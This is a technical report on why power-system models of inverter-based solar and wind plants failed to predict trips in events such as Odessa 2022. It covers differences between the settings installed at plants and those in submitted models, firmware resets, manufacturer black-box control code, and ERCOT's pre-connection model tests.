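Several inverters at Odessa tripped because the two halves of their dc bus were out of balance. Each inverter measures the voltages of its positive and negative terminals and trips if they differ by more than a threshold. An unbalanced grid fault causes a ripple on the dc bus, and if the inverter's inner controls suppress it too slowly, the difference crosses the threshold. All the affected inverters came from the same manufacturer, which already had a firmware upgrade that sped up these controls.

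Positive-sequence simulation misses this mechanism because it omits both the negative-sequence voltage that causes the ripple and the dc bus on which the ripple appears.

The same is true of reverse-current trips, in which a brief overvoltage on the ac side drives current backward into the dc side. These trips had a disproportionate effect in the Canyon 2 fire. The inverters treated reverse current as a major fault that someone had to reset by hand, and they stayed off for 81 minutes on average. NERC and WECC thought such short reversals were unlikely to damage anything.

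### Momentary cessation and slow recovery

Momentary cessation, by contrast, depends on the size of the voltage at the inverter's terminals, which a positive-sequence program does calculate. The models failed to predict it mostly because nobody had included it. Guttromson and Behnke explain that the engineers who developed the current generation of library models did not expect inverters on the transmission grid to behave this way.

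The library can imitate it only roughly. The electrical-control block has tables that limit the current according to voltage, and a user can set those limits to zero outside a chosen range. In Guttromson and Behnke's example, an inverter can inject up to 1.15 times rated active current while the voltage is between 0.75 and 1.1 times its rated value, and none outside that range. Two other parameters set the delay before active current resumes and how fast it rises.

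Real inverters may have several thresholds, each with its own time limit, but the model accepts only one low and one high value. NERC recommended entering the thresholds closest to normal voltage, so that the model would stop its current too often rather than too rarely. The block also has no delay for reactive current, so simulated voltage support returns immediately even if the real inverter delays it.

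Slow recovery often came from the plant controller, which enforces the grid operator's limit on how fast a plant may raise its output in normal operation. Operators set this limit to keep supply and demand in balance. During a fault, the inverters stop following the plant controller's commands. They begin to restore their output once the voltage recovers, but then the plant controller takes over again and applies the limit. As a result, some plants took up to two minutes to recover. The plant-control block can represent this limit, but only if the modeler knows that it applies after a fault.

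### How much of the loss at Odessa could the models have shown?

ERCOT's engineers assigned a cause to each site's loss in the 2022 event. The megawatt figures below come from ERCOT (2022), and the last column is based on the limits described above.

| Cause | Sites | Output lost (MW) | Can positive-sequence simulation represent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ac overcurrent | 3 | 445 | No |
| Phase jump | 3 | 385 | Only with a specially written model |
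| Ac overvoltage | 1 | 295 | No |
| Dc bus imbalance | 2 | 198 | No |
| Slow ramp after low voltage | 1 | 147 | Yes, with the right settings |
| Momentary cessation | 1 | 131 | Yes, roughly |
| Overfrequency | 1 | 50 | Not if the reading was false |
| Unknown or miscellaneous | 2 | 59 | Unclear |

In ERCOT's figures, the three causes marked "No" add up to 938 MW, or 55% of the solar loss. Adding the phase-jump trips, which the standard library also cannot reproduce, brings the total to 1,323 MW, or 77%. NERC's December 2022 report lists slightly different losses plant by plant, and there the same three causes account for about 954 of 1,711 MW. The 954 MW excludes Plant M, where the causes were mixed.

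These shares are approximate. NERC's report gives different causes for Plant J's trip in different tables. ERCOT attributed the plant's 196 MW to phase-jump protection, and moving that amount from one cause to another changes both shares by about 11 percentage points. At two plants, feeders tripped as well as inverters. A model that included only the inverters' protection would have been incomplete for those plants, and if the owners had fixed only the inverters, the feeder relays could still have disconnected part of the plant.

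According to the slides, positive-sequence simulation falls short because it cannot capture instantaneous quantities, does not represent the complicated logic of phase-locked loops, and has no dc bus. EMT simulation can include all of these. NERC had already concluded in its report on the 2021 event that EMT simulation could model every form of tripping found in its solar disturbance reports, though many of the EMT models that owners submit leave out some of the protection.

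### Where the standard models are still useful

EPRI reasonably objects to judging a whole type of simulation by one model. The phase-jump trips support that objection, since the problem lay in the standard model library and not in positive-sequence simulation itself. NERC accepts standard library models for studies of an entire interconnection. These studies track frequency, voltage and power flows across thousands of generators over many seconds, so planners mainly need to know each plant's total output, not the waveform at its inverters.

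For example, the first stability studies of momentary cessation after the Blue Cut report found possible problems across wide areas of the western grid when recovery took longer than half a second, so NERC and WECC tightened the earlier five-second recommendation to 0.5 seconds in 2018. They needed a simulation large enough to show what would happen if thousands of megawatts of inverters stopped supplying current at the same time.

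The argument no longer holds when the study is supposed to find out which plants will trip. A positive-sequence simulation can calculate what happens to the Texas grid after it loses 1,711 MW of solar output, but the user has to enter that loss as an input. If the plant models have no way of tripping, every plant stays connected in the simulation. NERC's slides state that positive-sequence models cannot ensure, before a plant enters operation, that it will ride through faults, and they recommend EMT models for this purpose.

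Simulating every plant in EMT detail would take far more computing and staff than most planners have. A speaker who was working on a NERC guideline acknowledged that burden but warned of notable reliability risks if planners skip the studies. The speaker was answering questions in writing from a webinar hosted by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2022), an association of grid engineers. NERC's slides suggest using EMT simulation to study ride-through and to check the plant's positive-sequence model, which engineers then use in the wider study.

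Checking an RMS model against an EMT model takes more than comparing two curves. *Control-Layer Interpretation of Reactive Power Recovery Limits in EMT–RMS Model Benchmarking* (Cheerla, Yogarathnam and colleagues, 2026) compared an EMT model of a 200 MW plant with a version built from standard library blocks, using four voltage disturbances that did not trip the plant. Active power matched closely, but after the models settled, their reactive power differed by 18.5 to 30.2 megavars.

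In the mildest test, the voltage fell by 3%. The EMT model settled at 67 megavars, close to the plant controller's target of about 66 at the point of interconnection. The library version had no such target, so its inverters increased their output to their full capability of 120 megavars. The feeders, transformers and other equipment inside the plant absorbed about 34, and 87 reached the grid. Entering the target as a hard limit in the library's plant-control block still left the results 24 to 32 megavars away from the EMT model's, and the limit conflicted with the plant's output at one of the starting points.

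Cheerla and colleagues studied a single plant, and they did not compare the EMT model, their more detailed reference, with field measurements. A planner studying frequency could have used either version. But a planner studying voltage with the library version would have expected nearly 30% more reactive support than the EMT model predicted, and ONS blamed Brazil's blackout on too little reactive support from wind and solar plants.

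## How do installed settings and firmware come to differ from the submitted model?

Even a simulation that calculates the right quantities needs the plant's actual settings, meaning the "as-left" settings that remain in the equipment when commissioning ends. The owner has to submit a model long before then, sometimes before anyone has chosen the inverter, and people keep changing the settings after the plant opens.

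### From application to commissioning

Suppose a developer applies to connect a 100 MW solar plant, and the transmission planner asks for a dynamic model while the developer is still comparing inverters. AES, which develops and owns such plants, acknowledged that developers often use generic information at this stage, according to the recap of ESIG's *November 25, 2025 Virtual Meeting* (2025). The manuals for the standard library models list default parameter values, so it is easy to produce a model that runs. NERC warned in its 2024 alert that these defaults are only a starting point to help the simulation initialize and cannot replace site-specific values.

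*Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, a commentary from MRO, one of NERC's regional bodies, describes models that owners submitted to planners with default values, outdated templates or no site-specific protection. It attributes these problems to limited checking by owners who depend on manufacturers and consultants. It does not count these models, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

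After choosing an inverter, the developer works with the manufacturer to tune the settings until the simulated plant meets the planner's requirements. The planner approves the model, and somebody then has to translate it into settings that the equipment accepts. AES finds that the parameters of library models do not correspond closely to those in real inverters, which makes these models hard to translate. The manufacturer's own models are easier, provided the manufacturer discloses the settings. But the turbine manufacturer Vestas said at the same meeting that an inverter has thousands of parameters, and that manufacturers obscure many of them to protect their intellectual property. AES now asks manufacturers for a statement that converts the approved model into a readable list for the commissioning crew.

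The manufacturer's validation report compares the model with tests of the product, and NERC does not expect those tests to use the settings of any particular site. The report can therefore be correct about the inverter even when the model has the wrong settings for the plant.

During construction, technicians have to replace the manufacturer's default settings with the approved ones in every inverter. AES loads the approved settings and immediately downloads them to check them, then does so again when the inverters are energized and when the whole plant is tested. At one plant, these checks showed that one set of inverters had different settings from the rest. A model that combines all the inverters into one equivalent generator cannot represent such a plant, whatever values the owner enters.

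In Texas, a large majority of recent ride-through failures involved only some of a plant's units, according to Hariharan's *2024 - 2025 IBR Ride-Through Events & Lessons Learned* (2025), a presentation by an ERCOT engineer. Differences in settings between units might help explain this pattern. Improper trip settings were a common finding, but so were failed backup power supplies, and voltage varies from one inverter to the next, so a partial trip does not prove that the settings differed.

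Crews make more changes during commissioning, many of them for good reasons. Mortenson, a construction contractor, told the ESIG meeting that its crews often retune the plant controller because the real plant responds differently from the model. Metering, filtering and communication delays affect the response, and models often leave out the communication delays. If a voltage measurement takes 0.2 seconds to reach the controller, for example, the controller keeps adjusting the plant's output for 0.2 seconds after the voltage has reached its target. An engineer who sees the plant overshoot will probably lower the controller's gain. The plant then works better, but it no longer matches the model the planner approved.

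Some makers of plant controllers stressed that they never change settings without the owner's approval. This is consistent with the contractor's account, because an owner can approve a change on site without anyone updating the model.

### What the manufacturers know

Inverter manufacturers told NERC that they often lose track of a plant after commissioning (*Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Report*, 2023). Whether they keep supporting it depends on the service contract. Owners can also change some settings themselves, so the manufacturer may have no record of the current ones.

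Vestas added that grid rules usually apply at the point of interconnection, so the company that makes the turbines or inverters is generally not directly responsible for meeting them. Manufacturers have an interest in saying this, but many owners did need help from the manufacturer or a consultant to give NERC their plants' settings. Consultants also had trouble getting the information from owners and manufacturers.

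After the 2022 Odessa event, the manufacturer's staff had to visit each site to change the firmware and parameters that caused ac overcurrent trips, and they did so only for owners who asked, according to NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar*. For some of the causes of tripping, the manufacturer told NERC that it did not plan to update other plants proactively. Two plants with the same inverters could therefore run different control code. The repair also changed the control strategy, so each repaired plant needed a new EMT model, while the old model still matched the unrepaired plants.

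### Firmware updates that undo a repair

A later firmware update can also undo corrected settings. Between March and June 2024, four faults on the western grid each cut between 532 and 1,046 MW of output from inverter-based plants. In one of these events, some plants tripped because a firmware update had restored the old values of settings that had been corrected, according to CAISO, NERC, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025).

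An owner who updated the model after the first repair would have had an accurate model only until the firmware update, even with all the paperwork in order. The three organizations do not give the number of plants affected or the output lost to the reset, so the case shows that resets happen but not how often. According to ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026), WECC's speakers still listed firmware resets among the root causes when they presented these events in March 2026. They attributed the trips to settings rather than to any fundamental limit of the equipment.

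In its May 2025 alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, NERC urged owners to track firmware changes and make sure updates do not reset control parameters to factory defaults. AES wants to go further by feeding some inverter settings into the plant's monitoring system, which could raise an alarm when a value changes, even if the manufacturer has not announced an update.

If a change at an operating plant in Texas affects its dynamic performance at the point of interconnection, ERCOT requires a new model, a list of the current and proposed settings, and a comparison of the simulated responses before and after the change. Hariharan notes that ERCOT may allow faster changes in the field when they improve ride-through. This seems sensible, because several plants failed again while their owners were still investigating the first failure.

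### What NERC asked owners in 2024

The cases above show how a plant can come to differ from its model, but they give little idea of how many plants do. The best available numbers come from NERC's June 2024 alert, which required every registered generator owner to state whether it owned an inverter-based plant connected to the high-voltage grid. About half of the respondents did, and they had to complete a worksheet for each plant listing its protection settings, control modes, reactive power capability and model parameters. Transmission planners and planning coordinators answered separate questions about their own requirements.

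NERC had asked for information that it expected owners to have at hand, but it extended the deadline from September 2, 2024 to November 1 because few worksheets had arrived and many owners had asked for more time. NERC (2025) reported the following April that several major owners had struggled to obtain even basic plant controller settings. Only 7% of owners had given planners both a standard library model and a manufacturer-specific one to compare, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date* (2025).

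NERC compared the settings that owners of 150 plants reported from the field with the values in their model files. It also compared them with the interconnection-wide case, the shared model of an entire grid that designated organizations assemble for planning studies.

| Parameter | What it determines | Field setting matches owner's model file | Field setting matches interconnection-wide case |
|---|---|---|---|
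| Frequency response flag | Whether the plant adjusts its output when grid frequency changes | 87% | 87% |
| Down-droop gain | How much the plant cuts output when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
| Up-droop gain | How much it raises output when frequency is low | 41% | 46% |
| Low-frequency deadband | How far frequency must fall before it responds | 42% | 35% |
| High-frequency deadband | How far frequency must rise before it responds | 40% | 33% |
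| Low-voltage ride-through threshold | The voltage below which its controls enter ride-through mode | 38% | 27% |
| High-voltage ride-through threshold | The voltage above which they do so | 52% | 37% |

The droop gain D converts a frequency deviation into a change in power. If Δf is the distance in hertz between the grid's frequency and the edge of the deadband, the change as a share of the plant's rated power is

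ΔP = −D × Δf / 60

With a gain of 20, a 100 MW plant cuts its output by 3.3 MW when the frequency is 0.1 Hz above the deadband. With a gain of 33, it cuts 5.5 MW. An error of 2.2 MW hardly matters at one plant, but it can matter in a study that adds up the responses of hundreds.

A plant enters ride-through mode when its voltage falls below a set threshold. Suppose that threshold is 0.9 times rated voltage in the model but 0.8 in the installed inverters. If a distant fault lowers the voltage to 0.85, the simulated plant enters ride-through mode and changes the current it injects, while the real plant keeps using its normal controls. A planner relying on the model would then expect voltage support that the real plant may not provide.

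### How far the match rates can be trusted

Owners reported the field settings to NERC, which did not download them from the inverters. A mismatch can therefore mean that the model is wrong or that the owner entered the wrong value in the worksheet. NERC had good reason to expect such errors because, in its 2023 survey of solar plants, one owner said its inverter manufacturer had not experienced inadvertent tripping at other sites, although the same equipment had been involved in past major disturbances.

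The 2024 data allow a rough check of the owners' accuracy, because the worksheet also asked them to type in their model's parameters. These entries should almost always have matched the model file, but they matched in only 69% of cases for the droop gains and 51% to 54% for the deadbands. So a large part of the apparent mismatch in frequency settings may come from errors in the worksheet. Some owners may have confused the units. Engineers often quote droop as a percentage, but the library model takes the reciprocal, so a 5% droop becomes a gain of 20. The model also expresses frequency as a fraction of 60 Hz, so a deadband of 0.036 Hz becomes 0.0006.

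The voltage threshold results are harder to dismiss. The typed parameters matched the model file in 93% and 95% of cases, so owners could evidently copy a number from their model. Yet for 62% of plants, they reported a low-voltage threshold in the field that differed from the one in the model. Some owners may have misunderstood the question, or deliberately chosen a model value that approximates several thresholds in the real inverter. But even if these explanations accounted for half of the mismatches, about three models in ten would still have the wrong threshold.

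The 150 plants may also not be typical. Owners with the poorest records were probably the least able to supply usable data, and if so, the match rates for all plants would be lower. NERC is confident that the mismatches show a significant breakdown in how models represent installed settings. That conclusion seems justified for the voltage thresholds, but the frequency data are better evidence of owners lacking reliable records than of a breakdown in the models. Missing records are also a serious problem, because no one can verify a model against settings that the owner cannot find.

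For five of the seven parameters, the interconnection-wide case matched the field settings less often than the owner's file did. It matched more often for the up-droop gain and equally often for the flag. The low-voltage threshold was the same in the owner's file and the interconnection-wide case for only 69% of plants. NERC does not explain why the two sets of files differ, but a case assembled from earlier submissions could easily contain old values. An owner can therefore correct its own model file while studies of the wider grid continue to use the old number.

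### Why tight protection settings make prediction harder

About two-thirds of the protection settings that owners reported in 2024 would disconnect the inverter at voltages or frequencies it could have tolerated. The 2023 survey found almost the same share, 68% of 6,751 answers, but it covered many of the same solar plants, so it is not independent confirmation.

NERC treats this mainly as wasted ride-through capability, but it also makes trips harder to predict. If every plant used the full capability of its equipment, a planner could learn the trip point from the manufacturer. When owners choose tighter settings, identical inverters can trip at different voltages, so the planner needs an accurate record from each site. In the 2023 data, many voltage settings were exactly on the boundary in NERC's ride-through standard or at round numbers. NERC concluded that whoever chose the boundary values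 was thinking about compliance rather than what the inverter could withstand.

Tight settings also leave less room for error in the simulation. Suppose an inverter can tolerate 1.4 times its rated voltage, but its owner has set it to trip at 1.2. A study predicts a peak of 1.17, and the actual peak is 1.22. The study misses the trip because of an error of 0.05, an error that would not have mattered with a setting of 1.4. NERC accepts that some margin is legitimate, because protection has to keep people and equipment safe. But a planner can judge whether a margin is large enough only if the model has the same trip setting as the inverter. According to ESIG (2026), participants in an industry forum on the new US ride-through rules thought early in 2026 that verified site data, including hidden protection functions, often matter more than extensive simulation.

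## Can simulation with the manufacturer's own control code close the gap?

An EMT simulation can predict a trip only if the model contains the controls and protection that cause it. The surest way to include them is to use a real-code model, which runs the inverter's own software inside the simulation. This avoids the errors people make when they copy the controls by hand. But the software is only one part of an inverter, and the planner usually cannot inspect the code.

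### How the inverter's program runs in a simulator

An inverter's control program runs at fixed intervals. Each time, it reads the measured voltages and currents, updates its stored values (such as timers and the estimated grid angle), and sends new commands to the transistors. To make a real-code model, the manufacturer adds a short piece of code, called a wrapper, to the program's source code and compiles the two into a dynamic link library (DLL), a file of machine instructions that another program can load and run. The wrapper specifies the inputs, outputs and adjustable settings, and how often the simulator should call the code.

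Suppose the controller runs its program every 100 microseconds and the simulator solves the electrical network every 10 microseconds. At every tenth step, the simulator passes the latest voltages and currents to the library and receives new commands, which it holds constant until the next call, as the real controller does between runs. Protection written into the program and set to act after 0.2 milliseconds, like the overcurrent protection at Odessa, therefore has about two samples to act on in both the simulation and the real controller.

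The alternative is for an engineer to build a copy by hand from design documents and the simulator's stock components. PNNL, a US national laboratory, warns of pitfalls in assembling custom models this way. A copy can reproduce normal operation well but omit code that matters only in a fault, such as a line that freezes the phase-locked loop when the voltage is very low.

A model that uses the manufacturer's code can still be invalid. NERC advises planners to confirm separately that the model matches the installed or planned equipment. The paper *Developing grid-forming converter controller DLL for real-time HIL simulations* warns that controls in a software-only model may differ from the code embedded in the controller. Engineers can check for such differences with a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects the physical controller to a real-time grid simulation.

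### Why manufacturers hide the code

Manufacturers compile or encrypt their control software because they compete on it, and a readable copy could reach a competitor through any of the owners, consultants and planners who handle a model. The planner gets a black box, with visible inputs, outputs and any settings the manufacturer has chosen to expose, but no access to the control logic. There is a good argument for accepting this, because manufacturers would probably send simplified controls if planners insisted on readable ones, and the simulation would lose the accuracy that real code was meant to provide.

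Planners dislike depending on models they cannot inspect. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL, 2026) lists vendors' black-box models among the obstacles to EMT studies, along with poor interoperability and the lack of standard formats. *Tuning IBR Plant EMT Models for Interconnection Requirements* (Kamel, 2026) calls the danger false compliance, in which a plant meets the requirements in the model but not in the field.

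Manufacturers reply that planners have often failed to say what they want. NERC partly agrees, attributing the missing protection in EMT models partly to a lack of requirements to include it. Stricter requirements can also be unclear. ERCOT no longer accepts generic models of plant controllers, but according to ESIG's *September 23 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025), people in the industry disagreed about what counts as "generic". The New York grid operator cautioned at the same meeting that modeling requirements can delay the date a plant starts operating, which also harms reliability.

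As a compromise, NERC suggests keeping the code hidden but making its settings accessible. In its checklist, NERC asks for access to the relevant control functions and parameters, a document that maps the product's settings to the simulation model's, and a way to trace each installed device to a particular inverter model and software version. A planner could then check a trip threshold without seeing the code that uses it.

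### What a planner can learn by probing a black box

The simplest probe is a step test. The planner lowers the simulated grid voltage, for example from 100% to 80% of its rated value, and records how much reactive current the plant injects and how quickly. Repeating the test at lower and lower voltages may reveal a trip threshold.

If a simulated inverter never trips, the product may be robust or its model may lack the protection, and a planner who can't see inside the model can't tell which. A planner also can't test every condition, because a trip may depend on the depth of the dip, its duration, the phase jump, the plant's output and the strength of the grid. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take 100,000 runs, or nearly a year on one computer at five minutes per run.

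In a frequency scan, the planner adds a small oscillation to the voltage or current at the inverter's terminals, measures the response, and repeats this at many frequencies. The results show how the inverter will interact with the surrounding grid, in particular whether a small oscillation between them will die out or grow.

Thakar and Ramasubramanian (2022), in *Intricacies of formulating measurement-based small signal models of inverter based resources*, set out the procedure for a simulated inverter on a 200 MVA base. They split voltage and current into a part in line with a rotating reference (d) and a part at right angles to it (q). For small changes, the two are related by four admittances, which measure how much current flows for a given change in voltage:

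Δi_d = Y_dd Δv_d + Y_dq Δv_q

Δi_q = Y_qd Δv_d + Y_qq Δv_q

One injection gives two equations for four unknowns, so each frequency needs two injections, one along each axis. A Fourier transform extracts the response at the injected frequency, and the engineer then fits a formula to the results for all frequencies.

Each step can go wrong:

- The injection has to be the right size. The inverter's rated current was close to 1,000 amperes. An injection of 0.01 amperes disappeared in numerical error, while 1,000 amperes pushed the inverter so far that its response was no longer proportional. Recommendations in the literature range from 0.1% to 10% of the rated value.
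- The injected frequency has to be one that the Fourier transform calculates. A one-second recording gives results at 1 Hz, 2 Hz, 3 Hz and so on, so an injection at 7.5 Hz spreads across its neighbors.
- The measuring instrument's own phase-locked loop can follow the injected oscillation and hide part of it. A loop with a bandwidth of about 46 Hz distorted the lower frequencies. Slowing it to 0.5 Hz removed the error, but the simulation took longer to settle.
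- A formula with too few terms misses real features of the response, and one with too many adds false ones.

Thakar and Ramasubramanian could catch these mistakes because they had built the inverter model themselves and could calculate the right answer. Three of the four admittances matched that answer closely, and the fourth, which was small, differed slightly. A planner using a manufacturer's black-box model has no such answer for comparison.

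The scan is also valid only at the operating point where the engineer took it, in this case 195 MW and 40 megavars. The engineer can learn almost nothing about tripping from it, because the injection has to stay small for the method to work and so normally stays well inside every protection threshold.

### What the manufacturers' models left out

NERC interviewed two inverter manufacturers about what their EMT models omitted. Some of the gaps would remain even with real code.

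The models could not reproduce trips caused by dc-side protection because they represented the dc bus as an ideal source, which holds its voltage constant whatever current flows. The ripple that tripped inverters at two Odessa sites in 2022 therefore could not appear in simulation. Compiling the firmware does not solve this, because the library contains only controls and protection. Modelers still have to represent the capacitors, filters and transformers separately. Under NERC's guideline, an ideal dc source is now unacceptable if it would prevent protection from operating during a grid disturbance.

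Some protections were hard-coded, so the user could not see them or change their settings. A simulation that runs the manufacturer's code should include these automatically if they are part of the compiled program. But inverters also have hardware protections outside the program, and NERC asks for both kinds in the model.

Manufacturers had also left out functions that nobody required. Real code is better suited to closing this gap than the others, because compiling the manufacturer's whole program includes those functions by default, while a separate version written for customers includes them only if the manufacturer adds them.

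Having an EMT model on file was evidently not enough. All fourteen affected Odessa plants with model records had one, but none of them had been tested for quality. ERCOT has required EMT models of inverter-based plants since 2015 but added verification and type testing only in February 2021 (Rose, 2026, *MOD-026 ERCOT Update*). Most of the affected sites had already failed in the May 2021 event, so they had probably submitted their models before ERCOT added those tests.

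ESIG's *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* states that none of the EMT models could recreate what happened in 2022, whereas NERC left open whether any of them could.

### Matching the model to the firmware

A compiled library is a copy of the program from a certain date, and it still runs that version after a technician installs new firmware at the plant. The simulator passes settings to the library separately, so a real-code model can run the right code with the wrong trip threshold.

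NERC recommends creating a new EMT model after any software change that affects a plant's electrical performance, and keeping a record that links each firmware version to a model version. Following this advice is difficult because several companies contribute to the model. ESIG's *EMT Model Creation and Benchmarking* (2025), a set of training slides, points out that manufacturers model only their own equipment, although some add a generic version of the feeders and transformers. When the files pass between companies, the recipient can easily mistake a generic part for the real design.

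Owners also have a reason to put off updating their models. ESIG's *June 24 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025) reports that, under the rules in force in mid-2025, a new model could trigger delays and another round of grid studies. An owner who discovers a discrepancy during construction therefore risks delaying the project by reporting it, while the planner gets most of the benefit.

Owners of older plants may be unable to get a model from the manufacturer. Matevosyan, Unruch and Richwine (2022), in *Electromagnetic Transient Analysis Simulation Tools*, note that manufacturers discontinue products or go out of business. NERC suggests that owners write modeling support for the life of the plant into their contracts, but this helps only if the manufacturer survives. Where no EMT model is available, EPRI's *Generic IBR EMT Model* (2023) offers a substitute. Its controls are designed to meet the performance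 requirements of IEEE 2800, a standard for inverter-based plants on the transmission grid. An old inverter may never have met those requirements, so the generic model is a questionable guide to its behavior. People disagree about whether older plants should need EMT models at all.

### The cost of running the code

EMT simulations of inverter-based plants typically use steps of 1 to 200 microseconds, according to EMTHub's *IEEE P3743 Introduction*. If the control code runs every 100 microseconds, simulating ten seconds requires 100,000 calls to the library for one inverter. A 100 MW plant may have dozens of inverters, and a regional study may include dozens of plants. NERC therefore generally recommends the usual shortcut of combining a plant's inverters into one, or into one group for each type.

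Planners cannot simplify the manufacturer's code to make the simulation run faster, because the code is hidden. One badly written model can also delay a whole study if it requires a very small time step or if the simulator cannot run two copies at once. NERC's checklist covers both problems.

WECC's *EMT Strategic Workshop Summary*, which covers a November 2025 industry workshop in the western United States, reports that late model revisions make the work harder. *EMT Modeling Guidelines, Applicable Standards and Resources* (Thant, 2026) lists model complexity and difficulty sharing model data among the challenges that a NERC survey found.

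### Attempts at a common interface

Many manufacturers' libraries work with only one simulation program, and sometimes only with one version of it or of the compiler. A planner who uses a different program has to ask for a new model. To solve this, the international association CIGRE and the engineering society IEEE have developed a common wrapper, described in CIGRE's *Guidelines for use of real-code in EMT models*. More than 100 people took part, including manufacturers, software developers and users. Any program that supports the wrapper can load the library, and the source code stays hidden. An old model could then keep running after its manufacturer had closed, although nobody could correct it.

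Only a few commercial EMT programs have adopted the interface so far, according to *EMT modelling and simulation of grid following converters in Modelica* (2026). It is not yet a formal standard, though an IEEE group is working on one, P3597. McDermott (2026) explains in *Electromagnetic Transient Model Interoperability* that P3597 needs to standardize the names of the inputs and outputs. Until then, two libraries can use the same wrapper but different names for the same voltage, so an engineer has to connect the signals by hand.

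McDermott also presents P3743, a draft IEEE format for exchanging the rest of the model. It has fields for the firmware version and its installation date, which would let a planner spot an outdated library without opening it, as long as the owner keeps the fields current. In March and April 2025, NERC's EMT working group had first asked the company that controls a widely used file format to add EMT data to it, without success.

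The same NERC group is drafting a white paper on a uniform plant model with a common user interface and internal structure. According to ERCOT's April 2026 summary, the draft also covers automated testing. If settings and signals were in the same place in every model, a planner could run the same tests on all of them instead of writing a new script for each manufacturer. A revised draft was due for discussion on August 20 (Henry, 2026, *August 2026 NERC Update*). In the western United States, WECC's *EMT Modeling and Screening Criteria SAR* proposes considering the common wrapper and a single format for submitting models.

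None of this would oblige a manufacturer to include dc-side protection. A mandatory standard could, but NERC's project on EMT modeling failed its first ballot in late 2025, and Henry listed it as on hold in August 2026. Another NERC paper, open for public comment that month, addresses accuracy more directly by giving guidance on validating models of individual inverters and plant controllers. According to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026), the team had been comparing such models with hardware-in-the-loop tests and developing numerical limits on how far the two may differ.

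## What do tests of a model before connection catch, and what do they miss?

Planners usually require a plant's model to pass a standard set of simulated disturbances before they use it in a study. According to EPRI, many utilities and grid operators have developed such tests so that they can resolve problems with the plant's owner beforehand. Australia has comparable acceptance tests. In Texas, ERCOT's *Dynamics Working Group Procedure Manual* (2026) gives the set-up and pass criteria for each test. The plant's owner runs the tests and sends ERCOT the plots and simulation files.

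### ERCOT's tests

The tester connects the plant model to an ideal voltage source, which holds whatever voltage and frequency the tester chooses, no matter what the plant does. The tests do not model the rest of the Texas grid. In most tests the plant starts at full output, and each simulation runs for at least 20 seconds. The owner repeats the tests in positive-sequence and EMT programs and plots the results on the same axes.

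| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flat start | Nothing | Voltage, power and frequency stay very close to their starting values |
| Small voltage step | Raises the voltage by 3%, and separately lowers it by 3% | Reactive power moves to or near its limit to oppose the change; active power holds steady |
| Small frequency step | Raises the frequency by 0.3 Hz, and separately lowers it by 0.3 Hz | Active power changes as the droop and deadband settings dictate |
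| Low-voltage ride-through | Drops the voltage to zero and raises it gradually to 90%; separately applies a series of dips | Reactive current supports the voltage; full active power returns within a second of recovery; no momentary cessation |
| High-voltage ride-through | Raises the voltage well above normal, then holds it at 110% | The plant absorbs reactive power, ideally within half a second, and keeps up its active power |
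| System strength | Applies a four-cycle fault, then weakens the grid connection, and repeats | Stable behavior on all but the weakest connections |
| Phase jump (EMT only) | Shifts the angle of the voltage instantly | No fixed threshold; the owner finds the largest jump the model survives |

The flat start matters because if a model drifts when nothing disturbs it, an engineer can't separate the drift from the response to a fault. The other tests find errors that are just as basic. ERCOT's examples of failures include a model that responded to a 3% voltage drop by raising its terminal voltage above 110% and tripping. Another absorbed reactive power during a deep dip, which would have pulled the voltage down further.

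In the frequency test, a 100 MW plant with a droop gain of 20 and a deadband of 0.036 Hz should cut its output by 8.8 MW when the frequency rises by 0.3 Hz. For a frequency drop, owners of wind and solar plants run the test twice, with and without power held in reserve. One model failed because it raised its output with no reserve, which a real plant could not do without more wind or sunlight.

The system strength test uses the short-circuit ratio (SCR), which is the fault power the grid can supply at the point of interconnection divided by the plant's rated output. On a weak grid, which has a low ratio, the plant's own current shifts the voltage that its phase-locked loop is trying to track. The tester sets the ratio through the reactance of the line between the plant and the voltage source:

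X = 100 / (SCR × P)

P is the plant's rating in megawatts, and X is in per unit on a 100 MVA base. For a 200 MW wind plant, X rises from 0.1 at a ratio of 5 to 0.42 at a ratio of 1.2. ERCOT expects stable behavior at ratios of 3 and above. It accepts a model that trips at 1.5 if the owner gives a technical reason. Batteries with grid-forming controls, which maintain their own voltage, must remain stable down to 1.2.

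The phase-jump test could have revealed the protection that tripped three sites at Odessa in 2022 if the EMT model included it. ERCOT suggests starting at 180 degrees and stepping down by 30 degrees at a time. A model that trips at 15 degrees would fail at every step, and the owner would have to try smaller jumps to find the limit.

The suite has no test with an unbalanced fault, although most real faults are unbalanced. The tests would therefore probably not reproduce the dc bus ripple that tripped two other Odessa sites, even if the model had a realistic dc bus. Each plant model is also tested alone, connected to an ideal source, so the tests can't show how neighboring plants affect one another.

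### Three questions that people confuse

An engineer can ask whether a model runs and behaves plausibly, whether the plant it describes would meet the grid's rules, or whether it matches the equipment on site. The flat start checks plausibility. The ride-through tests also check compliance with the rules, which ban plants from momentary cessation, or stopping their current at low voltage. A model that accurately shows a plant doing this therefore fails the criterion.

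ERCOT may accept a model that trips or misses a ride-through criterion if the owner explains why and cites any exemption the plant has. But no test in the suite shows whether the model matches the equipment, because the tester compares the model only with the criteria and with other models of the same plant.

### Checking the hardware and the settings

ERCOT has two further checks that involve real equipment. For what ERCOT calls unit model validation, a manufacturer, usually in its own laboratory, applies similar disturbances to a real inverter and its EMT model. The manufacturer also measures how both respond to small oscillations at every whole-number frequency from 5 to 55 Hz, on a strong grid and a weak one.

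*Before Clicking Run*, a presentation by an ERCOT engineer (Rose, 2023), reported that most models passed the comparison easily. It still exposed one model that was inaccurate at frequencies below the grid's and another with a ride-through error. Owners can reuse the results for every plant with the same inverter, so one correction can improve many plant models.

The inverter in the laboratory has "typical default settings", however, and the test leaves out the plant controller and the transformers.

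ERCOT therefore also requires a verification report on the site's settings. According to ERCOT's *RIWG Model Verification* (2022), the report should list the model's adjustable parameters beside the equipment's. In Rose's illustration, a frequency protection setting is 58.6 Hz in the model and 58.9 Hz in the field. When ERCOT required reports from all plants in 2023, several showed at least one wrong parameter.

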